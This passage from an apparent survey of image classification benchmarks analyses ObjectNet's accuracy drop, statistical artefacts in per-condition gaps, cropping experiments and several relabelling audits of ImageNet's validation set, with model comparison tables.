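Models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, the replication by Recht and colleagues, so the drop on ObjectNet is three to four times as large. On the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale that Recht's team used, ResNet-152's accuracy fell by 0.34 on ImageNetV2 and by roughly 1.05 to 1.2 on ObjectNet, which is still more than three times as much.

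Better ImageNet models also did better on ObjectNet, as they had on ImageNetV2, but six years of progress had not narrowed the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy. Later models trained on captioned web images have narrowed it. Seven annotators in a pilot test were about 95% correct on ObjectNet, much better than the 2019 models. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) found that ImageNet and ObjectNet images were about equally hard for people when cropped around the object.

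### Retraining on a few ObjectNet images

A drop this large might simply reflect differences in sharpness or colour balance between phone and Flickr pictures, which a model would adjust to after seeing a few examples. To test this, Barbu and colleagues made a single exception to their ban on training. They took the ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 and retrained only its last layer on a small number of ObjectNet images per class.

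| ObjectNet images per class used in retraining | Top-1 on the 113 overlap classes (%) | Top-1 on all 313 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | – |
| 8 | 39 | 23 |
| 16 | 45 | 28 |
| 64 | 50 | 31 |

The ObjectNet paper cites a survey of eleven other datasets in which training on eight images per class raised top-1 accuracy by about 37 points on average. On the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, the gain was 10 points. The paper concludes that ObjectNet is difficult because of its controls for background, viewpoint and rotation, not because of the particulars of its images.

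The comparison with the other datasets is loose, because models usually had to learn those classes from scratch and so had more room to improve. ResNet-152 had already been trained on more than a thousand ImageNet pictures of each of the 113 overlap classes. The test on all 313 classes is a fairer comparison, and 23% after eight images is indeed poor.

Retraining the last layer raises accuracy on the overlap classes from 29% to 50%, which recovers about half of the original drop. Some of this gain may come from an easier task, because the retrained layer probably chooses among 113 names instead of 1,000. The rest could come from adapting to phone cameras, to the objects people own or to ObjectNet's definitions of its classes. Retraining only the last layer is also a weak form of adaptation, because it can reweigh the features that the network already computes but cannot create new ones. If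 the fixed layers respond badly to phone pictures, the network would still perform poorly after retraining, even if rotation and background played no part. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that a simple mismatch explains the whole drop, but it does not show that the controls for background, viewpoint and rotation explain the rest.

### A gap that sorting creates by itself

The more direct evidence is a breakdown of ResNet-152's accuracy by condition. Barbu and colleagues report that the best and worst conditions differ by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They add that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels if one keeps only the better-performing conditions. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), where the paper appeared, at least one reviewer took this to rule out lighting and other variables as the primary cause of the drop.

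The gaps depend on how the team sorted the conditions. For each class, they ranked the conditions by the model's accuracy. They then averaged the top accuracies across all classes, then the second-highest, and so on, so the "best viewpoint" might be from above for plates and from the side for kettles.

Sorting viewpoints by accuracy within each class can reveal effects that a plain average over classes could hide, such as plates being easiest from above and kettles from the side. But sorting also produces a gap when the differences are due to chance. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 29% from every viewpoint. A class has about 164 photographs, or about 55 per viewpoint, so the measured accuracy might by chance be 35% from above, 30% at 45 degrees and 23% from the side. Sorting labels the first of these "best" and the last "worst", and the class contributes a gap of 12 points. Every other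 class contributes a positive gap too, so averaging over 113 classes cannot cancel the noise.

The expected size of this chance gap is easy to work out. Let a class have $n$ images, spread evenly over $k$ conditions, and let the model have accuracy $p$ in all of them. The measured accuracy in one condition then has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)k/n}$, and

$$\text{chance gap} \approx d_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,k}{n}}$$

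where $d_k$ is the average distance between the highest and lowest of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With $n = 164$ and $p = 0.29$, the figures are as follows.

| Control | Conditions ($k$) | Images per condition | Standard error (points) | $d_k$ | Gap from chance alone (points) | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 3 | 55 | 6.1 | 1.69 | 10.4 | 15 |
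| Background | 4 | 41 | 7.1 | 2.06 | 14.6 | 15 |

Noise alone could thus produce about two-thirds of the reported gap for viewpoint and nearly all of it for background.

These chance gaps are somewhat too high because the calculation assumes that every class has the average accuracy. Measured accuracy varies less by chance in a class where the model scores 5% or 80% than in one where it scores 29%. Assuming that accuracies differ between classes with a standard deviation of 20 points, which fits the range that Barbu and colleagues describe, the chance gaps shrink to about 9 and 13 points. Unequal numbers of images per class raise them slightly.

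The real gap and the chance gap are independent sources of variation, so they add as squares to give the reported gap. A rough estimate of the real viewpoint gap is therefore $\sqrt{15^2 - 10.4^2} \approx 11$ points, or 12 with the lower chance figure. The same calculation gives between 3 and 8 points for background. Viewpoint probably does matter to the model, and background may matter much less than the reported 15 points imply. The background estimate is fragile because the reported gap is so close to the chance gap.

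Rotation is harder to check. With 50 rotations and about 164 images per class, each class has about three images at each rotation. A model that was right 29% of the time regardless of rotation would get all three wrong for about 18 of the 50 rotations and all three right for about one. By chance, its accuracy would differ by around 90 points between the best and worst rotations. The reported 20-point gap must come from grouping the rotations or leaving out the extremes, and Barbu and colleagues do not explain which. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 points with five groups, or about 22 with six.

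The three reported gaps also appear too small to support the claim that good conditions restore ImageNet-level accuracy. They add up to 50 points, more than the drop of 40 to 45, but each is the difference between the worst condition and the best. ResNet-152's 29% is an average over all conditions, and moving from an average condition to the best one gains only about half of each gap, or some 25 points in total if the effects simply add. That would bring ResNet-152 to about 54%, compared with roughly 70% on ImageNet's pictures of the same classes.

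Picking the best combinations of conditions might close the rest of the gap, but even more of the gain would be due to chance. Choosing each class's best room and best viewpoint would raise accuracy by up to about 12 points even if neither had any effect. There are $4 \times 3 \times 50 = 600$ combinations of room, viewpoint and rotation, so most contain no image of a given class and the others usually contain one, which means that choosing the best combinations is the same as choosing the photographs that the model got right.

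### Analyses that would settle the question

The simplest fix is to rank the conditions on one set of images and measure the gap on another. For each class, a researcher would split the photographs at random into two halves, find the viewpoints with the highest and lowest accuracy in the first half, and compare the model's accuracy for those two viewpoints in the second half. Chance differences in the first half do not carry over to the second, so if viewpoint has no effect, the average gap there will be close to zero. The split makes the ranking noisier, so the method would somewhat understate a real effect.

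A permutation test would use all the images. The researcher shuffles the viewpoint labels among the photographs of each class, repeats the sorting, and records the gap. After a few thousand shuffles, the researcher can compare the real gap with the range that arises by chance. The test would also handle rotation, however it is grouped, and unequal class sizes. A regression could then use class, room, viewpoint and rotation to predict whether the model gets each photograph right, and estimate how much each control contributes with the others held fixed.

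None of these tests would quite show what caused the drop from ImageNet. That would require deciding in advance which conditions are typical of web photographs, such as an upright chair in a living room seen from the side, and measuring accuracy on the ObjectNet pictures that fit. If accuracy on those pictures was close to the ImageNet figure, the controls would explain the drop, but if it was still 30 points lower, most of the drop would have some other cause. *ImageNet-X* (2022) offers a starting point, because it labels ImageNet's own photographs by whether their pose, background, size, lighting and other properties differ from what is typical of the class.

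No one appears to have published any of these analyses for ObjectNet, even though each image comes with a record of its assigned conditions.

Experiments that change one property at a time support the general idea. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) compared accuracy on objects in a standard setting with accuracy on the same objects after one or more properties changed. Changes in pose, background and size reduced accuracy most, while changes in position and in the colour of the light made little difference. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) replaced the background of its pictures with plain grey. Most models got worse, but the strongest ones improved, so models differ in whether a background helps or hurts their accuracy. These results make it likely that ObjectNet's controls account for part of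 the drop, but they don't show how large that part is.

The selection problem also occurs outside ObjectNet. *Objaverse* (2022), a collection of three-dimensional models, compares how often a classifier recognises an object from one random angle with how often it does so from at least one of twelve. The difference is meant to show how much unusual orientations reduce accuracy. But a classifier with an independent 29% chance of recognising the object in each picture, whatever the angle, would succeed at least once in twelve tries for 98% of the objects.

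### Borji's objection: the models saw whole rooms

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, proposed a different cause. Barbu and colleagues call their six models "object detectors", but all are classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. ImageNet pictures mostly show one object from close up. An ObjectNet picture of a banana in a kitchen may also show a kettle, a plate and a chopping board, and a classifier that labels the picture "kettle" is marked wrong.

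To remove this difficulty, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the overlap classes and ran six models on only the contents of the box. When several objects of the class stood together, such as chairs around a table, the box included all of them if possible. The models were AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and MNASNet. Barbu's team had also tested three of them.

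Accuracy inside the boxes was 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures for whole images. Barbu's code was not available, so Borji also ran the whole images through the same code as the boxes. In that comparison, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher in the boxes. Accuracy on bananas, an extreme case, rose from 27% on whole images to 70% in boxes.

The two ranges differ because Borji's code gave lower scores than Barbu's on whole images. One possible reason is that Barbu's team ran each model on several altered copies of an image and combined the answers, a common technique that Borji did not use. Borji's comparison using the same code changes only the cropping, so 20 to 30 points is the better estimate of the effect of cropping in that set-up. The gain may be smaller in Barbu's set-up, where the models started from a higher score and the altered copies may already have included some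 closer crops.

Either way, much of the drop remains. The models in Borji's test still scored 25 to 35 points below their published ImageNet accuracy. Even if the full 30 points could be added to Barbu's results, Borji estimates that a gap of at least 15 points would remain, although subtracting 30 from a drop of 40 to 45 gives 10 to 15. Borji concluded that ObjectNet is much harder than ImageNet for these models and remains a good test of them.

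Borji's figures may also understate the gap between the two datasets, because Borji cropped the ObjectNet images but took the ImageNet scores from uncropped ones. ImageNet's objects fill only about a third of the picture on average, so cropping might raise those scores too.

Top-5 accuracy gives some evidence on how much clutter matters. If models usually failed by naming another object in the room, the labeled object's name should often appear among their next four guesses, and top-5 accuracy should drop much less than top-1 accuracy. Barbu and colleagues found the two drops about equal. Borji replies that in a crowded room all five guesses may correctly name other objects. Multi-label accuracy would settle this, but no one had labeled all the objects in ObjectNet's images.

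### What cropping changes

D'Amario and colleagues read Borji's result as showing that much of the drop comes from background bias, meaning that the models had learned to associate certain objects with certain places. If so, Borji's experiment would support Barbu's explanation. But cropping removes the unfamiliar room, removes other objects and makes the labelled object larger in the network's input. Any of these changes could improve accuracy.

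D'Amario and colleagues trained networks on photographs of dog breeds, where the background presumably reveals almost nothing about the breed. The networks still needed more training images to reach a given accuracy when the background was present than when the dog filled the frame. Irrelevant surroundings can therefore hurt a model even when it has not learned a misleading association between background and object.

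Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageNet-Hard* that an object's size and position in the image also affect accuracy. They enlarged or shrank each test image to 36 scales and cropped nine squares at each scale, which gave 324 framings per image. A 50-layer ResNet got 36.2% of ObjectNet's overlap images right with the standard framing, and 76.8% when an image counted as correct if any of the 324 framings led to the right answer.

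Picking the best of 324 attempts has the same flaw as picking the best viewpoint, but Taesiri and colleagues report a chance baseline alongside their results. They put it at 100% for ObjectNet, because a random guesser with 324 tries would be expected to hit the right class. The 76.8% therefore doesn't measure what good framing could achieve. The failures are more informative, because the network misnamed 23% of the images under every framing, compared with 3% on ImageNet, so neither clutter nor object size can be the only obstacle.

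The same study found that ObjectNet's objects sit unusually close to the middle of the frame. The network did up to 23 points better with squares from the centre than with squares from elsewhere, whereas on ImageNet the difference was at most about 5 points. Taesiri and colleagues attribute this to the tall, narrow shape of phone pictures. Before classifying an image, software usually shrinks it until the shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224 by 224 square. This discards 57% of a 9:16 phone picture and 43% of an ordinary 3:4 photograph.

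Enlarging the images before taking the central square raised the ObjectNet scores of all the ImageNet-trained networks in the study. A new model could therefore score higher on ObjectNet by relying more on the middle of the picture, without becoming better at recognising a chair on its side. Enlargement lowered the score of CLIP, the only image-text model in the study.

In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji (2022) tested two object detectors, which are built to search a scene and so should cope better with clutter. Both had been trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with a box around each object. EfficientDet's average precision fell from 51.2 on COCO's own test images to 23.9 on 5,875 ObjectNet images from 29 classes that COCO also contains. DetectoRS fell from 49.1 to 20.3. These drops may be inflated because Borji marked only one object per image, so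 a detector that correctly found a second object could have that counted as a false positive.

### Biases that remain in ObjectNet

ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's in many ways besides the three properties assigned at random. They show only household objects that people own and can safely pick up and turn over. This excludes live animals, cars, buildings, anything fixed to a wall, and anything too large or small to handle easily. ObjectNet therefore does not directly test recognition of the dog breeds that make up 120 of ImageNet's classes.

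The controls are imperfect. A worker can turn a mug upside down more easily than a bicycle, so the actual rotations still depend on the class. The recorded rotations are the ones the team requested, which may differ from those in the photographs. Spherical objects have only one rotation. Removing faulty pictures left some conditions with fewer images than others. Workers also chose where in the room to put the object and how much clutter to leave around it.

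Some cues still correlate with an object's class. Certain objects come in typical colours, and workers were more likely to hold some things than others. Borji noticed that almost every model did best on safety pins, which usually appear singly between someone's fingers at about the same distance from the camera. Hands make other objects, such as socks and shovels, harder to recognise by covering much of them. Barbu and colleagues say their objects are rarely hidden, and then only slightly, but Borji reports many pictures in which hands cover part of the object. One NeurIPS reviewer listed held and unnaturally placed objects among the biases the method introduces, and regretted that the controls did not include clutter and partial hiding. Mayo and colleagues later planned a version of ObjectNet devoted to partly hidden objects. Borji also found some wrong labels.

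ObjectNet's pictures also differ from ImageNet's because they were taken with phone cameras, often in poor indoor light, and because the objects themselves are different. ImageNet's photographs date from about 2012 or earlier and show the kettles, printers and mobile phones that people chose to post online, while ObjectNet's show whatever several thousand workers had at home some years later. A model might fail to recognize a printer because of its angle or because the training data included no printer of that design. Random assignment cannot separate the two causes when every ObjectNet printer is new to the model. Barbu and colleagues mention unusual examples of a class as one cause of the models' errors.

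ObjectNet also differs from daily life because it gives every condition equal weight. Most chairs stand upright and few are in bathrooms, so a household robot would see unusual arrangements far less often than they appear in ObjectNet. A model's average accuracy on ObjectNet could therefore be well below its accuracy in an ordinary home. But a robot that has to pick up a knocked-over chair must recognize it in an unusual position, and a set of posted photographs would contain hardly any such examples.

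## Relabelling ImageNet's validation images

ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet test models on new photographs. Other researchers had people relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. In the most thorough of these audits, from 2026, Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that a third of the photographs show objects from several of the thousand classes. The new labels raise the scores of multimodal language models, which take images as input and respond in text, by 5 or 6 percentage points, but hardly change the score of the best ImageNet classifier, which seems to have learned many of the labelling mistakes.

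### Kinds of label fault

The most common fault is that a photograph shows several objects from ImageNet's list of classes but has only one label. Beyer and colleagues show a photograph labelled "hammer" that also contains a screwdriver, a power drill and a carpenter's kit. The label on such a picture may not name the main object. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues asked people to pick the main object in 2,156 images with several objects. In 650 of them, most people picked something other than the labelled object. For instance, pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a whole military uniform.

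Other labels are plainly wrong. Volkov and colleagues found a photograph labelled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. A much harder error to spot was a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" that turned out to be a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. For *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) had an expert check the validation images of four classes from the weasel family. The label was right for 68% of the "minks", 44% of the "weasels", 32% of the "polecats" and one of the 50 "black-footed ferrets". Kisel and colleagues also counted 797 validation images that are pixel-for-pixel copies of training images but have a different label, so a classifier that has memorised the training label is marked wrong.

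Some classes are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". WordNet defines a sunglass as a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but the images collected for both classes show sunglasses. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" have the same problem. In both pairs, a model cannot determine from the image which of the two labels ImageNet assigned to it.

Some photographs show nothing that belongs to any of ImageNet's classes. For example, the weasel-family classes include pictures of voles, which have no class in ImageNet. Every available label is wrong for these pictures, but a prediction that matches the stored label still counts as correct in top-1 accuracy.

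Wild animals make up more than a quarter of the dataset, and its makers consulted no wildlife experts. In *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick reviewed the 269 wild-animal classes with ecologists, who judged that 11.5% lacked a clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with other classes.

ImageNet's original yes-or-no check was bad at catching such faults. Tsipras and colleagues repeated it with other labels that models had suggested for the same images. For nearly 40% of the images, workers confirmed some other label at least as often as ImageNet's own. Workers accepted far fewer labels when they saw the candidates side by side and had to choose.

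### Multi-label accuracy

Multi-label accuracy avoids penalising a model for naming another valid object. To define it exactly, let $L_i$ be the set of labels that reviewers accept for image $i$, let $L_i^*$ be the same set plus any duplicate classes of its members, and let $p_i$ be the model's best guess. For a set of images $I$, of which the images in $N$ have no accepted label,

$$\text{multi-label accuracy} = \frac{1}{|I \setminus N|}\sum_{i \in I \setminus N} \mathbb{1}\left[p_i \in L_i^*\right]$$

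where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On the picture of tools, "hammer" and "screwdriver" both count as correct. Top-5 accuracy also forgives a model for naming the screwdriver first, but it gives the model four spare guesses on pictures of a single object, where it needs none.

Tsipras and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy was more than 10 points lower on images with several objects than on images with one. The difference almost vanished under multi-label accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if it matches any object in the image, so models had mostly been naming an object that was present.

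Volkov and colleagues leave out the images in $N$, as the formula does. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, an earlier partial relabelling of 625 classes, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instead counted every answer on these images as correct. This gave each model full marks on 4.3% of the images.

### Early audits, 2020 to 2021

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set in 2020. To propose labels, they chose six models whose combined proposals covered 97% of the labels that five experts had accepted on 256 trial images. The models proposed about seven labels per image. If all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it unchecked. For the remaining 24,889 images, five raters said whether each proposed object was present, and a statistical method gave more weight to raters who seemed more reliable. For animals, the original label counted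 as a sixth rating. Including the unchecked labels, 46,837 images ended up with at least one label and 3,163 with none.

A 50-layer ResNet scored 76.1% on the original labels and 82.9% on the new ones. The original labels, scored against the new ones as if they were a model's guesses, reached 90.0%. Two models already scored slightly higher, at about 90.5%.

Later gains in original accuracy also came with smaller gains in multi-label accuracy. Beyer and colleagues ordered their models by original accuracy and fitted a line to each half. An extra point of original accuracy was associated with 0.86 points of multi-label accuracy among the weaker, generally earlier models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger, later ones.

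A little bookkeeping shows what a slope below 1 means. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy on the original labels and $M$ its multi-label accuracy. Ignoring the images without accepted labels,

$$M - A = \text{(valid answers other than the original label)} - \text{(matches with original labels that raters reject)}$$

where both terms are shares of all images. With a slope of 0.51, $M - A$ shrinks by 0.49 points for each point that $A$ rises. The better models must therefore be naming other valid objects less often, or repeating rejected labels more often, or both. If the raters are right, neither change makes a model better at recognising things. But the raters were not experts, and a model that has learned to tell terriers apart may match a correct breed label that they wrongly rejected.

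Beyer and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that models learn ImageNet's labelling habits. More than 75% of the "desktop computer" images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one of the accepted labels at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71.1% of the time, so they must have learned something about which label such an image tends to get. Beating random guessing is only weak evidence of a habit specific to ImageNet, though, because many people who have never seen the dataset would also call the whole arrangement a desktop computer.

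Tsipras and colleagues have a better test, because they asked people which object was the main one. Annotators labelled 10,000 images, ten per class, choosing from a short list of candidates drawn from the predictions of ten models. When most annotators chose a main object other than the labelled one, models still predicted the original label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. A model can learn, for example, that a picture with both a spiked helmet and a uniform usually has the helmet's label, which helps on ImageNet but is of little use elsewhere.

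In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a 50-layer ResNet to flag 5,440 validation images with unlikely labels. Five workers then saw each image with its original label and the model's predicted alternative, and could choose either, both or neither. For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three workers chose the original label alone. A majority chose the alternative for 1,428 of these images, both labels for 597 and neither for 293. The other 598 had no majority.

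The 5.8% leaves out faults that the model did not flag. Experts who checked a sample of unflagged images found fault with 16.0% of them, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate to nearly 20% of the validation set. More than half of that consists of labels that are correct but incomplete. Without those, the experts rejected 6.9% of the unflagged images and 28.3% of the flagged ones. Weighted by the size of each group, this gives

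$$0.891 \times 6.9\% + 0.109 \times 28.3\% \approx 9.2\%$$

for labels that are actually wrong.

The same study is known for a reversal in model rankings on the 1,428 images with a clear correction. NASNet ranked first of 34 models by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the systematic errors in the labels. However, the 50-layer ResNet had proposed every corrected label in this set, which favoured similar networks. That ResNet itself rose to second place. Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking on the validation set as a whole.

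### The 2026 reannotation

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators in-house instead of hiring crowdworkers, so that the annotators could ask questions and get feedback as they worked. They sorted the thousand classes into 97 related groups and gave each group to one annotator, where possible someone who knew the subject. The team included car and dog enthusiasts but no experts on wildlife species.

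Before labelling anything, the annotator looked through the pictures of each class and wrote a working definition in a shared table. ImageNet's makers had started with a dictionary definition and then gathered pictures. For example, the class "ear, spike, capitulum" is defined as the spike of a grain plant, but nearly all its pictures show corn, on the cob or in some other form. The team generally preferred redefining a class to throwing out its images.

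The annotator then drew a box around each object and named it. The software suggested five boxes from an object detector and the 20 most likely classes from an image-text model, which learns from captioned pictures and picks the class name that best fits an image. Annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions.

The team repeatedly changed its labelling rules. At first it wanted every visible object labelled, but annotators who zoomed in kept finding things a few dozen pixels wide, such as a minivan in a picture of a balloon, which they could recognise only from the setting. The labels then depended on how closely each person looked, so the team switched to objects that a viewer notices straight away. Disputes over whether a toy gun counts as a gun, or a face in a mirror as a face, led the team to add tags for renditions and reflections. The team occasionally gave several annotators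 the same images without telling them and compared the results. Annotators are now going through all the images again under the final rules, and Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes.

| What the new labels show | Images | Share of 50,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One class, same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4 |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6 |
| One class, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5 |
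| Several classes, none of them the original label | 1,387 | 2.8 |
| No listed class | 1,886 | 3.8 |

The last three rows add up to the 12% of labels that are wrong, which therefore include the 3.8% of images with no listed class. Images with several classes make up 33.3%.

By these counts, a model that named only things actually in the picture could score at most 87.9% top-1 on the original labels, and only if it chose the original label whenever that label was valid. EVA-02, the best classifier in the study, scores 90.7%, so it must sometimes give the original label when that label is wrong.

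### How the scores change

The next table compares accuracy on the original labels with multi-label accuracy on the new ones. Both columns leave out images with no listed class and treat duplicate classes as one.

| Model | Type | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95 | 77.04 | +6.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54 | 77.64 | +5.10 |
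| SigLIP 2 (largest) | Image-text model | 86.74 | 88.99 | +2.25 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised classifier | 87.07 | 88.23 | +1.16 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised classifier | 89.82 | 90.52 | +0.70 |
| EVA-02 | Supervised classifier | 91.33 | 91.38 | +0.05 |

Supervised classifiers, which train on images with class labels, gain least from the new labels. Their high scores leave fewer errors that the new labels could count as correct, but this doesn't fully explain the small gain. When the original label is wrong and the picture shows one other listed class, GPT-5.4 names that class 46.1% of the time and EVA-02 only 35.6%, although EVA-02 is far ahead on pictures whose original label is valid.

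Volkov and colleagues attribute this to how much each model relies on ImageNet's training labels, which have the same faults. All 50 "canoe" pictures in the validation set show kayaks, and so do many of the training pictures. A supervised classifier therefore learns to label kayaks "canoe", while an image-text model has to rely on the class name. In a test by Kisel and colleagues in 2024, one such model got 48% of these pictures right when the class was called "canoe" and 100% when they renamed it "kayak".

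The published figures allow an estimate of how often EVA-02 repeats a wrong label. It matches the original label on 90.73% of all 50,000 images, or about 45,365. By the new labels, it is right on 27,799 of the images in the first row of the table of label counts and 14,772 of those in the second, so at most 42,571 of its matches can be with valid labels. The other 2,800 or so, which account for 5.6 points of its score, must be with labels that the annotators rejected. About half of them are on the 1,886 pictures that show no listed class, where EVA-02 still gives the original label 75% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 40%. The wrong label may sometimes be the nearest one on the list, but this applies equally to both models, so it doesn't explain why EVA-02's lead is about twice as large on these pictures as on pictures with a single, correct label.

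Kisel and colleagues found the same pattern in their partial relabelling, including in two versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from images without class labels. The version that classified pictures by class name gained 4.1 points from the new labels, while the version that copied the labels of the most similar ImageNet training images gained 1.4. The two versions also differ in size, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

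### The cropping test

Volkov and colleagues also cropped out each of the 96,051 boxed objects and asked models to name it. EVA-02's accuracy fell 33.5 points, from a multi-label accuracy of 91.4% on whole images to 58.0% on the crops. Accuracy fell by 25 to 31 points for the other supervised classifiers, 18 to 19 for the image-text models, and 16 for Gemma 4, the only multimodal language model in this test. Volkov and colleagues conclude that supervised classifiers depend heavily on the surrounding scene.

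The size of the loss is misleading, because cropping also makes the task harder. On a whole picture, a model may name any object it likes. With crops it has to name every object, including small ones that turn blurry when enlarged. A fairer comparison uses only the largest object in each image and demands that object's label both times. Volkov and colleagues report accuracy on these largest crops, and accuracy on the whole image against the largest object's label can be worked out from their other results. For EVA-02 it is

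$$\frac{31{,}448 \times 91.5\% + 16{,}666 \times 58.8\%}{48{,}114} \approx 80.2\%$$

where the first term covers images with one class and the second images with several.

| Model | Whole image, any valid label (%) | Whole image, largest object's label (%) | Crop of largest object (%) | All crops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 58.0 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 59.1 |
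| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 89.0 | 78.5 | 82.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 59.7 |

Removing the surroundings of the largest object thus does not lower the accuracy of the supervised classifiers, and it raises that of the other two models by about 4 points. Their apparent loss of 11 points on these crops comes entirely from the stricter scoring.

The differences between models on the full set of crops are more informative, since every model is tested on the same crops with the same labels. SigLIP 2 is 2 points behind EVA-02 on whole images but 13 points ahead on crops. Even Gemma 4 scores slightly higher than EVA-02 on crops. EVA-02 loses its ImageNet lead when small objects are shown on their own, probably because supervised classifiers train on whole photographs in which the labelled object is usually large.

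Borji's experiment cropped ObjectNet's images but not ImageNet's. These results suggest that cropping makes little difference for supervised classifiers on ImageNet, at least for the largest object.

### Why the audits disagree

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the two relabelings of the full validation set, one by Beyer and colleagues and the other by Volkov and colleagues. The relabelings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images, but because most labels are right, even two relabelings that rejected labels at random, at the same rates, would agree on 77%. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one relabeling rejects, only 3,008 are wrong according to both. Another 4,448 are wrong only according to Beyer and colleagues, and 2,402 only according to Volkov and colleagues.

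One reason is that Beyer's raters could accept only labels that the models had proposed. Guo points out that they accepted none for 6% of images, compared with the 3.8% in which Volkov's annotators, who could choose any class, found no object from ImageNet's classes.

The audits also disagree about what the classes mean. All 50 "canoe" labels are wrong if an audit uses the dictionary definition, but right if it defines the class by its pictures. Volkov and colleagues tend to define classes by their pictures, which must lower their count of wrong labels. In their 2024 review, Kisel and colleagues found that 57% of the validation images had been checked by more than one audit, and that the audits gave identical labels to little more than half of these.

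Estimates of how many images show several classes vary even more: 11.0% for Northcutt and colleagues, 14.9% for Beyer, 18.3% for Shankar, 21.6% for Tsipras and 33.3% for Volkov. Northcutt's workers saw only flagged images, with only two labels for each, while Volkov's annotators began by looking for every object. There is no single true figure, because the answer depends on how small an object can be and still count.

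### Whether model suggestions sway annotators

All these audits showed annotators labels suggested by models, and an annotator who is unsure may accept a suggestion. Beyer and colleagues relied on models even more, because they never checked the images on which six models agreed with the original label. A kayak mislabelled as a canoe would therefore keep that label if all six models had learned to make the same mistake.

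Kisel and colleagues' 2026 study gives some idea of how much suggestions affect annotators' labels. Annotators re-examined 2,972 images on which their first labels contradicted the original one. They saw four answers in random order, without the sources: their team's own first labels, the original label, and the answers of SigLIP 2 and GPT-4o, an older multimodal language model. In about half the cases where GPT-4o disagreed with the first labels, annotators adopted its answer or added it to theirs. As a result, GPT-4o's accuracy on these images rose from 34% to 55%.

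GPT-4o's suggestions may have corrected real mistakes, or people may have accepted them because they seemed plausible. The sources were hidden, so people weren't deferring to a famous model, but they may still have tended to agree with any suggestion they saw. To separate these explanations, the team would have needed a second group of annotators to look again without suggestions, or with some deliberately wrong ones. The question also matters for the 2026 labels, because annotators now see answers from multimodal language models during their final check, and Volkov and colleagues accept that this may influence them.

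Showing raters suggestions from multimodal language models probably doesn't explain why those models gain most from relabelling. Beyer's raters finished in 2020 and saw no such suggestions, yet GPT-5.4's accuracy rises from 71.3% on the original labels to 77.5% on theirs, while EVA-02's rises only from 90.7% to 91.4%. Part of each gain comes from leaving out images without accepted labels, but this doesn't change the contrast between the two models.

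### Comparing new scores with old ones

A model's multi-label accuracy can be several points higher than its top-1 accuracy for the same predictions, because multi-label scoring counts more answers as correct and usually leaves out images with no correct answer. Multi-label accuracy also depends on whose labels a researcher uses. Volkov and colleagues show this by scoring the same models on four sets of labels.

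| Labels | Images scored | EVA-02 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50,000 | 90.7 | 71.3 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 9,684 | 84.7 | 73.9 |
| Beyer and colleagues | 46,837 | 91.4 | 77.5 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 19,549 | 96.3 | 78.2 |
| Volkov and colleagues | 48,114 | 91.4 | 77.6 |

EVA-02's score differs by almost 12 points between Tsipras's labels and Shankar's. By Volkov's labels, it scores about 91% on both subsets, so the choice of images does not explain the difference. Shankar's reviewers judged every top prediction from 72 models, so their labels probably include most of the valid answers that another ImageNet classifier would give. Tsipras's annotators, by contrast, chose from a short list and could pick only one name per object.

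A 91% score from 2026 therefore can't be compared with a 76% score from 2016. For a stricter score, Volkov and colleagues suggest using only the 31,448 images that show exactly one listed class. EVA-02 scores 91.5% on these images and GPT-5.4 scores 77.9%, but researchers would have to test older models on the same images to compare them.

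## The errors that remain, and why hard test sets collect wrong labels

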